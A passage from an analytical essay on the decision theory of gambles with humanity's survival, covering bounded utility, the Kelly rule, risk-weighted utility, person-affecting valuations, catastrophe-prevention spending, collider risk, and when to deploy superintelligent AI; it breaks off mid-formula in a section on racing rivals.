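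Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, thinks decision theorists have been too quick to adopt bounded utility. The standard theory of infinite sums allows only one positive infinite value, so a St Petersburg gamble, a 50% chance of one, and one with every payout doubled all have the same expected value. Ord instead uses the hyperreals, a number system with infinite numbers of many different sizes, and identifies an infinite sum with the sequence of its running totals. For the St Petersburg gamble, this sequence is 1, 2, 3 and so on, which he calls ω. Doubling every payout gives 2, 4, 6 and so on, or 2ω, and a 50% chance of the gamble is worth ω/2, so the method ranks the three prospects correctly. But a billionth of ω is still larger than any finite number, so an agent who used this method would be reckless enough to give up any future of finite value for a one-in-a-billion chance of the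 gamble.

One of Rogero's readers doubted that limits help, arguing that any problem at infinity practically exists already at some large finite stage. If we cut the St Petersburg gamble off after 100 rounds, its expected value is only 100 units, but a player has less than a 2% chance of winning more than that. The table of coin flips supports this objection when the limit is distant. But a near limit changes what the player does, and even a distant one removes the obsession with infinity.

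### What happens elsewhere

Bounded value has another drawback, perhaps the most serious one for bets on survival. How much a new good adds depends on how close the total value already is to the limit, and that total may include things nobody can affect. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that the value of ancient societies or alien civilizations should affect which actions are best today.

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with a utopia whose records describe a happy past. Its historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a history as bad as ours. If the records are accurate, the world's total value is already near the limit, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If they are fake, the same benefit to a few people adds a good deal. So helping a few people only if the records are fake could be better than helping everyone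 only if they are accurate.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* separates limits on the value of the whole universe from limits on the difference humanity makes to it. If the universe contains many other civilizations, anything humanity does is a tiny part of the total. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch, so a limit on the universe's value would still leave the value of humanity's future almost proportional to that future's size.

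On the gradual curve from the table, with a limit of ten times the starting value and nothing of value elsewhere, the break-even risk for a second Earth is 45%, and the player refuses Cowen's bet. If happy aliens elsewhere in the universe, beyond the reach of the bet, add a million Earths' worth of good, and the same curve applies to the universe's total, the break-even risk rises to 49.99995%. The player then accepts, so the decision to gamble with the Earth depends on whether the aliens exist.

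Suffering among aliens could also matter. Mogensen considers an S-shaped utility curve, which levels off at both ends and is steepest where the world as a whole is neither good nor bad. Someone who uses this curve and thinks suffering predominates in the universe will place the world on the lower half, where the curve bends upward, so they may seek out risks with human survival that they would otherwise avoid.

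A limit on humanity's own contribution would keep the aliens out of the calculation, but Forethought points out that it can lead people to choose an option that is worse at every level of probability. Bad outcomes also have to be counted. Suppose goods and bads have separate limits of equal size, and Common-sense utopia is more than halfway to the upper one. A civilization that filled every reachable star would then lose over half the achievable value if one star system's worth of its resources went into producing bads. On this view, winning a bet on a much larger civilization could be worse than having a small one without serious suffering.

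MacAskill and Assadi doubt that badness has any limit. They imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and a gamble that would either end this future painlessly or make it ten times as large. It seems reasonable to accept only if the chance of enlarging it is below about 10%, which means treating ten times as much suffering as ten times as bad. But if goodness has a low limit and badness has none, the worst possible use of 10^22 star systems is more than 10^22 times as bad as Common-sense utopia is good. Even a tiny chance of that outcome would make V0 negative. Extinction, valued at zero, would then be better than survival, so a bet would be worth taking for its chance of causing extinction.

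A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, thought such futures very unlikely because beings whose lives were worse than death could end their own lives. The reader made an exception for suffering created deliberately as a threat. Whoever created it would presumably also prevent escape, so the reply is a reason to think the worst futures less likely, but it doesn't rule them out. A very low probability isn't enough to dismiss them when weighed against 10^22.

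Most people will be unsure whether value has a limit, and this uncertainty also favors the bet. Forethought gives an example with three equally plausible views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on an unbounded view and 0.8 on two bounded ones, which averages to 0.53. The highest acceptable risk when giving up the utopia for a chance at the best feasible future is therefore 47%, compared with 20% on either bounded view alone.

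Even that figure depends on the arbitrary assumption that the difference in value between the best future and extinction is the same on all three views. If the value of the utopia were the same on all three instead, the best future would be worth 10,000 utopias on the unbounded view and 1.25 on each of the others. The average would be about 3,334, making the acceptable risk 99.97%. Beckstead and Thomas prove more generally that if people apply expected utility theory to moral uncertainty and follow any judgment shared by all the views they find possible, then giving any weight to a reckless view makes them reckless.

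### Changing the rule instead

Another way to avoid ruin is to let value grow without limit but stop ranking bets by their expected value. Gamblers and investors already have such a rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. Suppose a bettor repeatedly stakes a fraction f of current wealth on an even-money bet, with a probability p of winning each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Wealth after many rounds is a product of these factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and by the law of large numbers the average growth per round settles toward

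p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is highest when f = 2p − 1, so the bettor should stake 2% of current wealth at a 51% chance of winning and 50% at a 75% chance.

Bankman-Fried thought the Kelly rule was too cautious for him. In 2020 he considered a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the amount staked. Under the Kelly rule, he noted, someone with $100,000 would stake about $10,000. He said he would probably stake $50,000, because his utility was closer to linear than logarithmic. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, replies that he misunderstood the rule, because its logarithm comes from the way repeated bets multiply a bettor's wealth and the bettor need not have logarithmic utility.

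Constantin is right about the derivation, but it doesn't prove that Bankman-Fried made a mistake. As she explains, staking everything every time produces the highest average wealth, while the Kelly rule produces the highest median wealth, with half of bettors ending up with more and half with less. Someone whose utility is linear in money has a reason to prefer the higher average. Her better argument is that Bankman-Fried's utility shouldn't have been linear, even if he gave everything away. A donor funds the best projects first, so the second billion dollars does less good than the first.

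The Kelly rule also requires a bettor who can stake a small part of their wealth many times. With a 51% chance of winning each round, a bettor who follows the rule stakes 2% of their wealth at a time. They need about 1,000 rounds for their median fortune to grow by 22%, but they never go broke. Cowen's player can't stake 2% of the Earth and keep the rest. That player gains the same 22% on average in only ten rounds, but with a 99.88% chance of ruin. Applying the logarithm to the value of the whole future would make extinction infinitely bad, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No prize could then justify any risk of extinction, and almost everything humanity does might carry some.

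Another of Rogero's readers suggested judging the game by its median outcome. This rule handles a long series of bets well but single bets badly. A single flip at 51% has a median result of two Earths, so the player accepts. Two flips have a median of zero, so the player refuses to commit to two in advance. But after winning the first, the player faces another single flip and accepts that too, and so on until the Earth is gone. The rule also rejects a 49% chance of any prize, however large.

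Ignoring very small probabilities leads to a similar conflict. Someone who disregards anything less likely than one in 100,000 won't commit to more than 17 flips in advance, but will never have a reason to refuse the next one. Beckstead and Thomas add that almost any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail, so someone following the simple version of the rule could end up ignoring everything.

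The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a more systematic alternative, in which a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. In a bet with two outcomes, the player starts with the value of the worse one and adds the improvement that winning would bring, multiplied by r(p), a function of the probability of winning. When ruin is worth zero, the bet is worth taking if

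r(1 − q) × V1 > V0.

If r squares the probability, a 51% chance of winning counts as 26%, and the prize must be worth about 3.8 times the stake for the bet to break even. For a prize that doubles the stake, the break-even risk of losing falls from 50% to 29%. A risk-neutral player who thinks value rises with the square root of the number of Earths has the same break-even risk.

Mogensen reports that Buchak considers an r(0.5) of one-sixth close to the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A player with that attitude would demand a prize worth six times the stake at even odds. But Beckstead and Thomas observe that r(p) is above zero whenever p is, so if value has no limit, a big enough prize still justifies any risk short of certain loss.

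Buchak argues that we should be especially cautious when our choices mainly affect future people, because we don't know their attitudes to risk and shouldn't impose gambles on them that they could reasonably reject. Pettigrew has used a version of this argument to conclude that a risk-averse altruist should prefer extinction. Mogensen objects that a person's attitude to risk in their own life doesn't carry over neatly to a whole population. He constructs a lottery with 100 tickets in which two people who both square probabilities prefer the same option, although the other option produces more total welfare whichever ticket comes up, so respecting their attitudes would guarantee a worse total. Buchak's argument is also hard to apply to people who will exist only if humanity survives, since they have no level of welfare in the outcomes where they never live.

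Welfare elsewhere in the universe also causes problems for risk weighting. Mogensen compares a sure gain of 2 units of welfare with an even chance of gaining 1 or 4. Someone who squares the probability of each improvement values the gamble at 1 + 3 × 0.25, or 1.75, and takes the sure gain. Now suppose the world already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. When this welfare is included, the gamble scores 5.57 and the sure gain 5.4, so the same person takes the gamble. The sure gain no longer leads to a sure total, so the gamble's extra risk matters less.

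When uncertainty about the rest of the universe is large enough, the squared rule gives nearly the same answers as expected value. The prize it requires for a 51% bet on humanity's survival then falls from 3.8 times the stake toward 1.96 times. A player could avoid this by considering only what happens on Earth, but would then sometimes choose an option that is less likely to reach any given level of total value.

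*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) bases a general decision theory on avoiding such choices. It uses stochastic dominance, in which one option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. When Cowen's bet is considered alone, neither option dominates, because playing has a better chance of two Earths and refusing has a better chance of at least one. A player who rejects only dominated options may therefore play or refuse. But a reader of *St. Petersburg Demon* noted that great uncertainty about the rest of the world brings this rule close to expected value as well.

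## Counting only people alive now

The calculations so far give equal weight to every year of life, including years lived by people who will be born only if humanity survives. Many people think this is a mistake. They hold the person-affecting view, which says that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that a person who never exists loses nothing. On this view, extinction would still be a disaster because it would kill everyone alive, but the births it prevented would not make it worse. The strict form of the view counts only effects on people who already exist.

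A milder version also counts future people who will exist whatever we choose. The difference matters for climate policy, but not for a bet that risks extinction. If the player might lose, no future person is certain to exist, so both versions give the same stake.

An obvious objection to the strict view is that it permits burying waste that will poison people in 2300. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that British radiation guidelines, by contrast, gave people at any future time at least as much protection as people now. He also proposes asking whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did, supposing the planet stayed habitable. The number of deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes probably cares a good deal about later generations. Kent thought there had been too little debate to know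 what most people would answer.

The average person alive today has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. For eight billion people, the stake is 320 billion years of life, or 40 years of today's world. That is only 7% of the 550 years that Ord's all-cause risk implies, but even a 1% risk of ruin amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War.

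Counting only people alive now removes the reason to gamble in Cowen's game, even though it makes the stake smaller. The second Earth would hold new people, and creating them does nothing for anyone alive now. Bankman-Fried had assumed that the two Earths could not interact, so the people on the first would not gain a trading partner either. The prize adds no value (V1 equals V0), so a player who counts only existing people should refuse the bet, however small the risk.

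### What living people would pay

Economists can put a price on this stake without counting future generations, because the value of a statistical life is based on what living people pay for their own safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the figure of about $10 million that US agencies use. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Because the payment protects the rest of a person's life, it makes sense to spread it out. If the danger lies 10 or 20 years ahead, the payment comes to between 5% and 10% of income each year.

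That is what removing the risk would be worth, but money may not remove it. Jones's model therefore has a typical person divide an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − p(x))βV.

Here p(x) is the risk of extinction, which falls as x rises, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it to the present. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good through safety as it would through consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

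s/(1 − s) = e × p × L,

where L is the value of remaining life in years of consumption, and e is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones first puts in cautious round numbers. With an e of 0.01, a risk of 1% and an L of 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so spending a little under 2% of income is worthwhile.

His full model needs more assumptions. In the main case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The curvature, γ, is 2, and future generations are given no weight. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

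| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was around 0.3%.

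The weak point is the effectiveness of spending, since nobody knows how much safety a year's GDP would buy. Jones therefore draws the uncertain values at random ten million times. The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1%, and it is at least 1% in 65% of the draws. But in a third of them it is zero, because the risk is low or money hardly reduces it. With his main assumptions about effectiveness, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 0.24%. So valuing existing lives highly doesn't guarantee that safety spending is worthwhile.

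Effectiveness doesn't matter for a bet, because refusing it removes the whole risk. With L = 180 and γ = 2, doubling everyone's consumption for a year is worth half a year's consumption at today's level. The break-even risk is therefore 0.5/180, or about 0.28%. That is low for such a large prize, even though the calculation leaves out people not yet born.

### What governments do pay

Governments spend far less than these figures would justify. In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Chevalier (2025) looks at asteroid defense, where the danger is better understood and the public supports the work. NASA showed in 2022 that it could push an asteroid off course. Chevalier estimates that ten years of such work, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion, halved the risk that an impact would kill the US population, a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 over the decade.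 With 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's method would justify spending ten times as much.

People outside the United States would also benefit. If the largest asteroids would kill everyone, halving that part of the risk would save about 57,000 lives worldwide in expectation, and the cost would fall to around $50,000 per life.

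Chevalier offers several explanations for the low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, whereas Jones has to assume the two are equally bad. They may be poor at judging very small probabilities. Or each country may hope that another will pay, since a deflected asteroid spares everyone. The last explanation seems especially relevant because, by Chevalier's account, almost all the money comes from the United States and Europe. If free-riding is the cause, low spending is weak evidence of how much people value survival.

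Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already requires much more spending on prevention. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, some ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They describe a package of measures, including better vaccines, monitoring for new pathogens and research on AI safety, that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

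If the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so counting only them reduces the benefit by about a fifth, to $517 billion.

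Shulman and Thornley support the figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment, not a derivation. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their own best guess is 0.5 points. For Americans alive today, the package would still pay for itself at 0.08 points, but not at 0.05.

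Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving future generations out. If the loss of those generations were overwhelmingly bad, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that. Policies based on the interests of living people would require much smaller sacrifices, and Shulman and Thornley think they would provide most of the same safety.

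### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

A dispute over a particle collider shows how much is still at stake when the risk is tiny. Before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York started its heavy-ion collider, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei until it consumed the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or turning many stars into strange matter. One group concluded that the risk over the collider's ten-year run was below two in 100 million, and called this bound "safe and stringent".

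Kent multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound, one in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000. Kent's reasoning is hard to fault, though the leader of the first group called this kind of multiplication "absurd". No government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. A risk-averse society should like an equivalent chance of killing everyone even less.

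The bound is only an upper limit, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well have been zero. He objected that the physicists had presented the bound as enough reassurance on its own. The second group withdrew its reassuring language after he criticized it. The first group had written that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, although its bound would allow a better-than-even chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

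To find a suitable limit, Kent used the British rules on nuclear waste, which capped the yearly risk of killing a handful of people at one in a million. Applying the same standard to the whole population gives a limit of about 10^−15 a year. The physicists' tighter bound was two million times higher, so it fails even on the person-affecting view. If ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, counting them too lowers the limit to 10^−22, which is ten million times stricter.

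The waste rules don't count what the collider might discover, and Kent concedes that this objection is partly fair. A cost-benefit test would count possible discoveries. Richard Posner, an American judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to such risks in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), and Jones cites him as arguing from the value of life that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid them. At $10 million a life, 120 deaths cost $1.2 billion. At $1 million, a rough allowance for lower incomes elsewhere, they cost $120 million. If the risk were at the bound, the collider's discoveries would have to be worth at least that much more than the cost of running it. The benefits would also have to come within the lifetimes of people alive now, because the person-affecting view leaves later people out of both the benefits and the losses.

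A larger benefit can change the answer. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere were above three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that meant accepting up to about 7,000 expected deaths for a weapon he hoped would win the war. Kent found no calculation that could have produced the three-in-a-million figure.

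### From 40 years to 1,400

The prize that could matter most to living people is a much longer life. Bostrom, whose earlier rule told altruists to concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe, deliberately sets future generations aside in his 2026 paper and asks what superintelligent AI would do for people who already exist. He supposes that it would cure aging, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Remaining life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the alternative is 40 years, launching the AI raises life expectancy when

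(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk of ruin below 97%. The stake is as large as it was for the collider, but here it is only a thirty-fifth of the prize. If AI merely added 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Bostrom therefore compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some medical breakthrough everyone now alive will die too.

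The comparison depends on nothing else curing aging. Several readers of the paper objected that ordinary medicine might do so within the lifetimes of many people now living, and that Bostrom's main calculation gives this no probability. That chance should be included in the stake, V0. If existing people have a 20% chance of reaching 1,400 years without superintelligence, V0 rises from 40 years to 312, and the break-even risk falls to 78%. A 50% chance lowers it to 49%. Bostrom considers such a breakthrough separately and agrees that it could justify a much longer wait.

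### How the launch date moves

The bet can also be delayed. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk each year, but people keep dying at a rate of 2.5% a year. The table applies his formulas to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. Each row adds one assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumption added | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
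|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 97% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 44% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% | about 9 years | 31% |

Discounting reduces the prize far more than the stake, because nearly all of the prize's 1,400 years lie far in the future. The prize falls to the equivalent of 33 years, while the stake falls from 40 to 18. This makes the bet less attractive, and people lose less by waiting for safer AI.

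Better quality of life can reverse this effect. If life is much better from the first day after launch, part of the benefit comes early, and an impatient person doesn't want to put it off. In this example, a 3% discount rate delays the launch if life afterward is less than about one and a half times as good as life now, and brings it forward if life is better than that. If later life is ten times as good, discounting shortens the wait from about eight years to five months.

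The last row assumes that the value of a life rises with its discounted, quality-adjusted length to the power 0.74, which Bostrom takes from research in health economics. This assumption may overstate the bet's value. He remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, but on this curve they should accept a risk of up to 40% for the doubling. If someone would accept no more than 10%, a curve of the same shape fitted to that answer lowers the break-even risk for 1,400 years from 97% to 42%, without any discounting. If they would accept only 1%, the break-even risk is 5%. Bostrom's high figures therefore depend on how much people want very long lives, which can't be determined from estimates based on ordinary life spans.

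The best date also varies from person to person. If only years of life count, someone who expects to live eight more years should want the AI at once in this example, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait about 15. Bostrom adds that prioritizing the worst off favors an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. A later launch would be favored if a life were essentially complete at about 70, but he rejects that view because much of what makes old age unappealing is poor health. He recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the finished system and safety may improve fastest.

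### Whose bet is it?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds this line of argument reckless. He points out that in some of Bostrom's cases, the recommendation is to launch immediately at a 95% risk of extinction. He thinks most people, if asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would ask what the questioner had been smoking rather than name a percentage. He also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population.

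The surgery comparison makes this objection stronger. A heart patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, but whoever launches a superintelligence makes that choice for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom sees this disclaimer as a way to make a bold case while keeping a modest one to retreat to.

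One reader of the paper tested the 97% figure against a different bargain. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of people who die. In the model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the certain killing monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is worse, because it will probably leave no survivors.

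Bostrom replied that the 97% is the level of risk up to which a launch raises life expectancy on the model's assumptions, not a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. He noted that the simple model ignores the distribution of gains and the diminishing value of extra years. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers match. He is right about what the formula proves. His reply also means that someone who accepts the person-affecting view needs a further reason before acting on the figure, because caring only about existing people doesn't commit anyone to adding up their years.

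Other readers doubted that everyone would get the long life. If only one person in ten did and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%. But the other nine would face that risk without gaining anything, so their own break-even risk would be zero. Failure could also be worse than death. If it meant 1,400 years of servitude, as bad as the long life would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

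The most common complaint was that living people care about more than their own years of life. They also want their children to do well and the world to go on after them. On children, Bostrom replies that the young also care about their parents and grandparents, who would gain from an earlier launch, so concern for family may roughly cancel out. This reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to survive, which only extinction would frustrate.

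Giving later generations even a modest weight can greatly reduce the break-even risk. Suppose the future without the bet is worth 10,000 years of today's world, and winning gives existing people their 1,400 years but leaves everyone else's prospects unchanged. The break-even risk is then 91% if later people count for 1% as much as people now, 57% if they count for 10% as much, and 12% if they count equally. If the future is worth 830,000 years, as it would be after a single century of danger, a weight of 1% lowers the break-even risk to 14%.

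Another reader asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and only years of life count, they would wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

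## Waiting for better odds

People can put off many bets on humanity's survival until the odds improve, just as the heart patient in Bostrom's comparison can wait until surgeons get better at the operation. When they can, the best alternative to betting now is to bet later at a lower risk. The stake, V0, has to include the value of that option, which can make V0 much larger than the value of a future in which nobody ever bets.

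### What a delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much humanity loses by delaying its expansion to the stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. The stars could therefore support 10^38 minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. If only biological humans count, at 10 billion per star, the loss is still more than 10 trillion lives a second.

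These figures seem to call for the fastest possible progress, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. A delay loses only the years of the delay, while extinction loses all the years that would have followed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if humanity could use them for only one billion, a delay of 10 million years would lose just 1% of the total. Bostrom therefore values a cut of one percentage point in existential risk at more than 10 million years of delay. Any delay that people can realistically cause lasts years or decades, so someone who counts all lives equally should put safety first. (According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use the phrase for what humanity would lose by failing to expand, not for the cost of delay.)

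Bostrom's exchange rate assumes that humanity won't die out while it waits. If it could, greater safety justifies a much shorter delay. When success is otherwise almost certain, raising its chance by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 10,000 years at Ord's natural extinction risk of one in a million a year, and about ten years at the Stern Review's 0.1% a year. Pure time preference also shortens the acceptable delay, to four months at a rate of 3% a year. Bostrom noted in 2003 that speed matters more on the person-affecting view, because people alive now have to survive long enough to benefit. His 2026 launch dates quantify that trade-off.

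### When to stop waiting

Suppose the bet's risk of ruin, q, falls each year by a fraction s of its current level. While the player waits, humanity faces the background risk h, and pure time preference reduces the value of a later prize by ρ a year. Seen from today, a bet placed after t years is worth

e^(−(h + ρ)t) × (1 − q) × V1,

where q is the risk at that time. Waiting a little longer raises the chance of winning at a rate of sq a year. It also shrinks the whole expression at a rate of h + ρ, which costs (h + ρ)(1 − q). The best moment comes when the gain and the cost are equal:

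sq = (h + ρ)(1 − q), or

q = (h + ρ)/(s + h + ρ).

The player should wait until the risk falls to that level, then bet. If s is 5% and h is 0.1%, a player with no time preference should wait until the risk falls to 2%, while a player who discounts at 3% a year should bet once it falls to 38%. If the risk starts at 50%, the first player waits 65 years and the second waits five. Waiting raises the expected value of the bet from 50% of the prize to 92% for the first player, but only to 52% for the second.

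When ρ is zero, this is the rule from Binder's 2021 model of AI deployment, which Bostrom cites as a forerunner of his own. The model compares the one-off risk of launching a superintelligent AI with the risk that builds up while humanity goes without one. The only goal is for humanity to survive, so the only drawback of waiting is that something else may kill everyone first.

Worryingly, the model implies that smaller groups may launch too early for humanity as a whole, because each will use its own background risk. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction should launch once the risk falls to 17%, while humanity should wait until it falls to 2%. If researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, the government will launch when it would otherwise have waited, so a real improvement in safety will make extinction this year more likely.

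The simple rule leaves out the value that people enjoy while they wait. Life goes on during the delay, which makes waiting cheaper. A formula in Bostrom's 2026 paper includes this value, and it can be rearranged as

q = (1 − V0/V1) × (h + ρ)/(s + h + ρ),

where V0 is the value of the future if nobody ever bets. The first factor is the break-even risk for a bet that the player must take now or never, and the second is the simple rule. If the risk never falls, s is zero, the second factor is 1, and the player is back to the now-or-never bet. The table uses the same values of s and h as before.

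| Prize, as a multiple of the future with no bet | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | If the player can wait, ρ = 0 | If the player can wait, ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.0% | 19% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.8% | 34% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 2.0% | 38% |

A patient player who can wait should therefore refuse a risk of more than 2% even for an unlimited prize. Suppose the future without any bet is worth 1,000 years of today's world, the prize is worth 10,000, and the risk is 50% now. Betting at once has an expected value of 5,000 years, but a player with no time preference could wait 67 years for the best moment, and that plan is worth about 9,250 years. The stake is then 9,250 years rather than 1,000, which lowers the break-even risk for betting today from 90% to 7.5%.

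All of this depends on s, which nobody knows for the bets that matter most. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies the problem in a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that a year's pause at the start would cut this to 40%, so each month of safety research removes 8.3% of the later danger. At that pace, a patient player facing a background risk of 0.1% a year would wait about seven years. If research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75%, the year's pause would leave a risk of about 57%.

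Gan also separates the danger of building a stronger AI from the danger of running existing ones. A pause stops the first but not the second. If existing systems are dangerous, h should include that danger, which shortens the best wait unless safety research reduces it too.

### Waiting to see whether the danger is real

Delay can be useful even if nobody makes the bet safer, because time may reveal whether there was any danger. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows this benefit in a model economy that can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In its numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of eventually proving disastrous, and if it does, this happens after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it by then would be unable to switch back, and each would suffer damage worth one to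 five times its output.

Every year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. On these numbers, the probability of a future disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

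If the new technology grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong and because growth offsets discounting. Acemoglu and Lensman discount at 4% a year, so growth of 2.6% leaves a net rate of 1.4%, and growth of 3.8% leaves only 0.2%. Most of the benefits then lie far in the future, and a short delay loses little of their total value. The timing rule gives longer waits at low values of ρ for the same reason. But when the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up the best adoption path.

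Companies that bear only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely.

The model's argument for patience applies only partly to a bet on survival. A government can keep a harmful technology out of schools while factories use it, but it can't confine extinction to one sector. The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology. If the danger of a superintelligence would show only after someone launched it, years without harm before the launch would be little evidence of whether launching was safe. Waiting would then help only if people used the time for research and testing.

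### When someone else may bet first

A player can wait only as long as its rivals do. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the AI company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he called the delay "substantial" because American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead their Chinese competitors by more than six months to a year. Waiting six weeks removes about 0.6% of a risk that falls by 5% a year, and about 11% of a risk that falls as fast as the one in Gan's scenario.

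Gan allows a delay of 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. A year could still make development much safer. In one plan, a company spends the whole year on safety research and then resumes development at the old pace. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so AI research takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the company can put the rest into safety. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. But customers get no service until development is complete, 30 months after the start.

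If a rival is about to bet, even a year may be unavailable. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any human mental work. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the country that deployed it gets a prize worth V while the other gets nothing. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each country D. The leader's expected payoff is

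πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is
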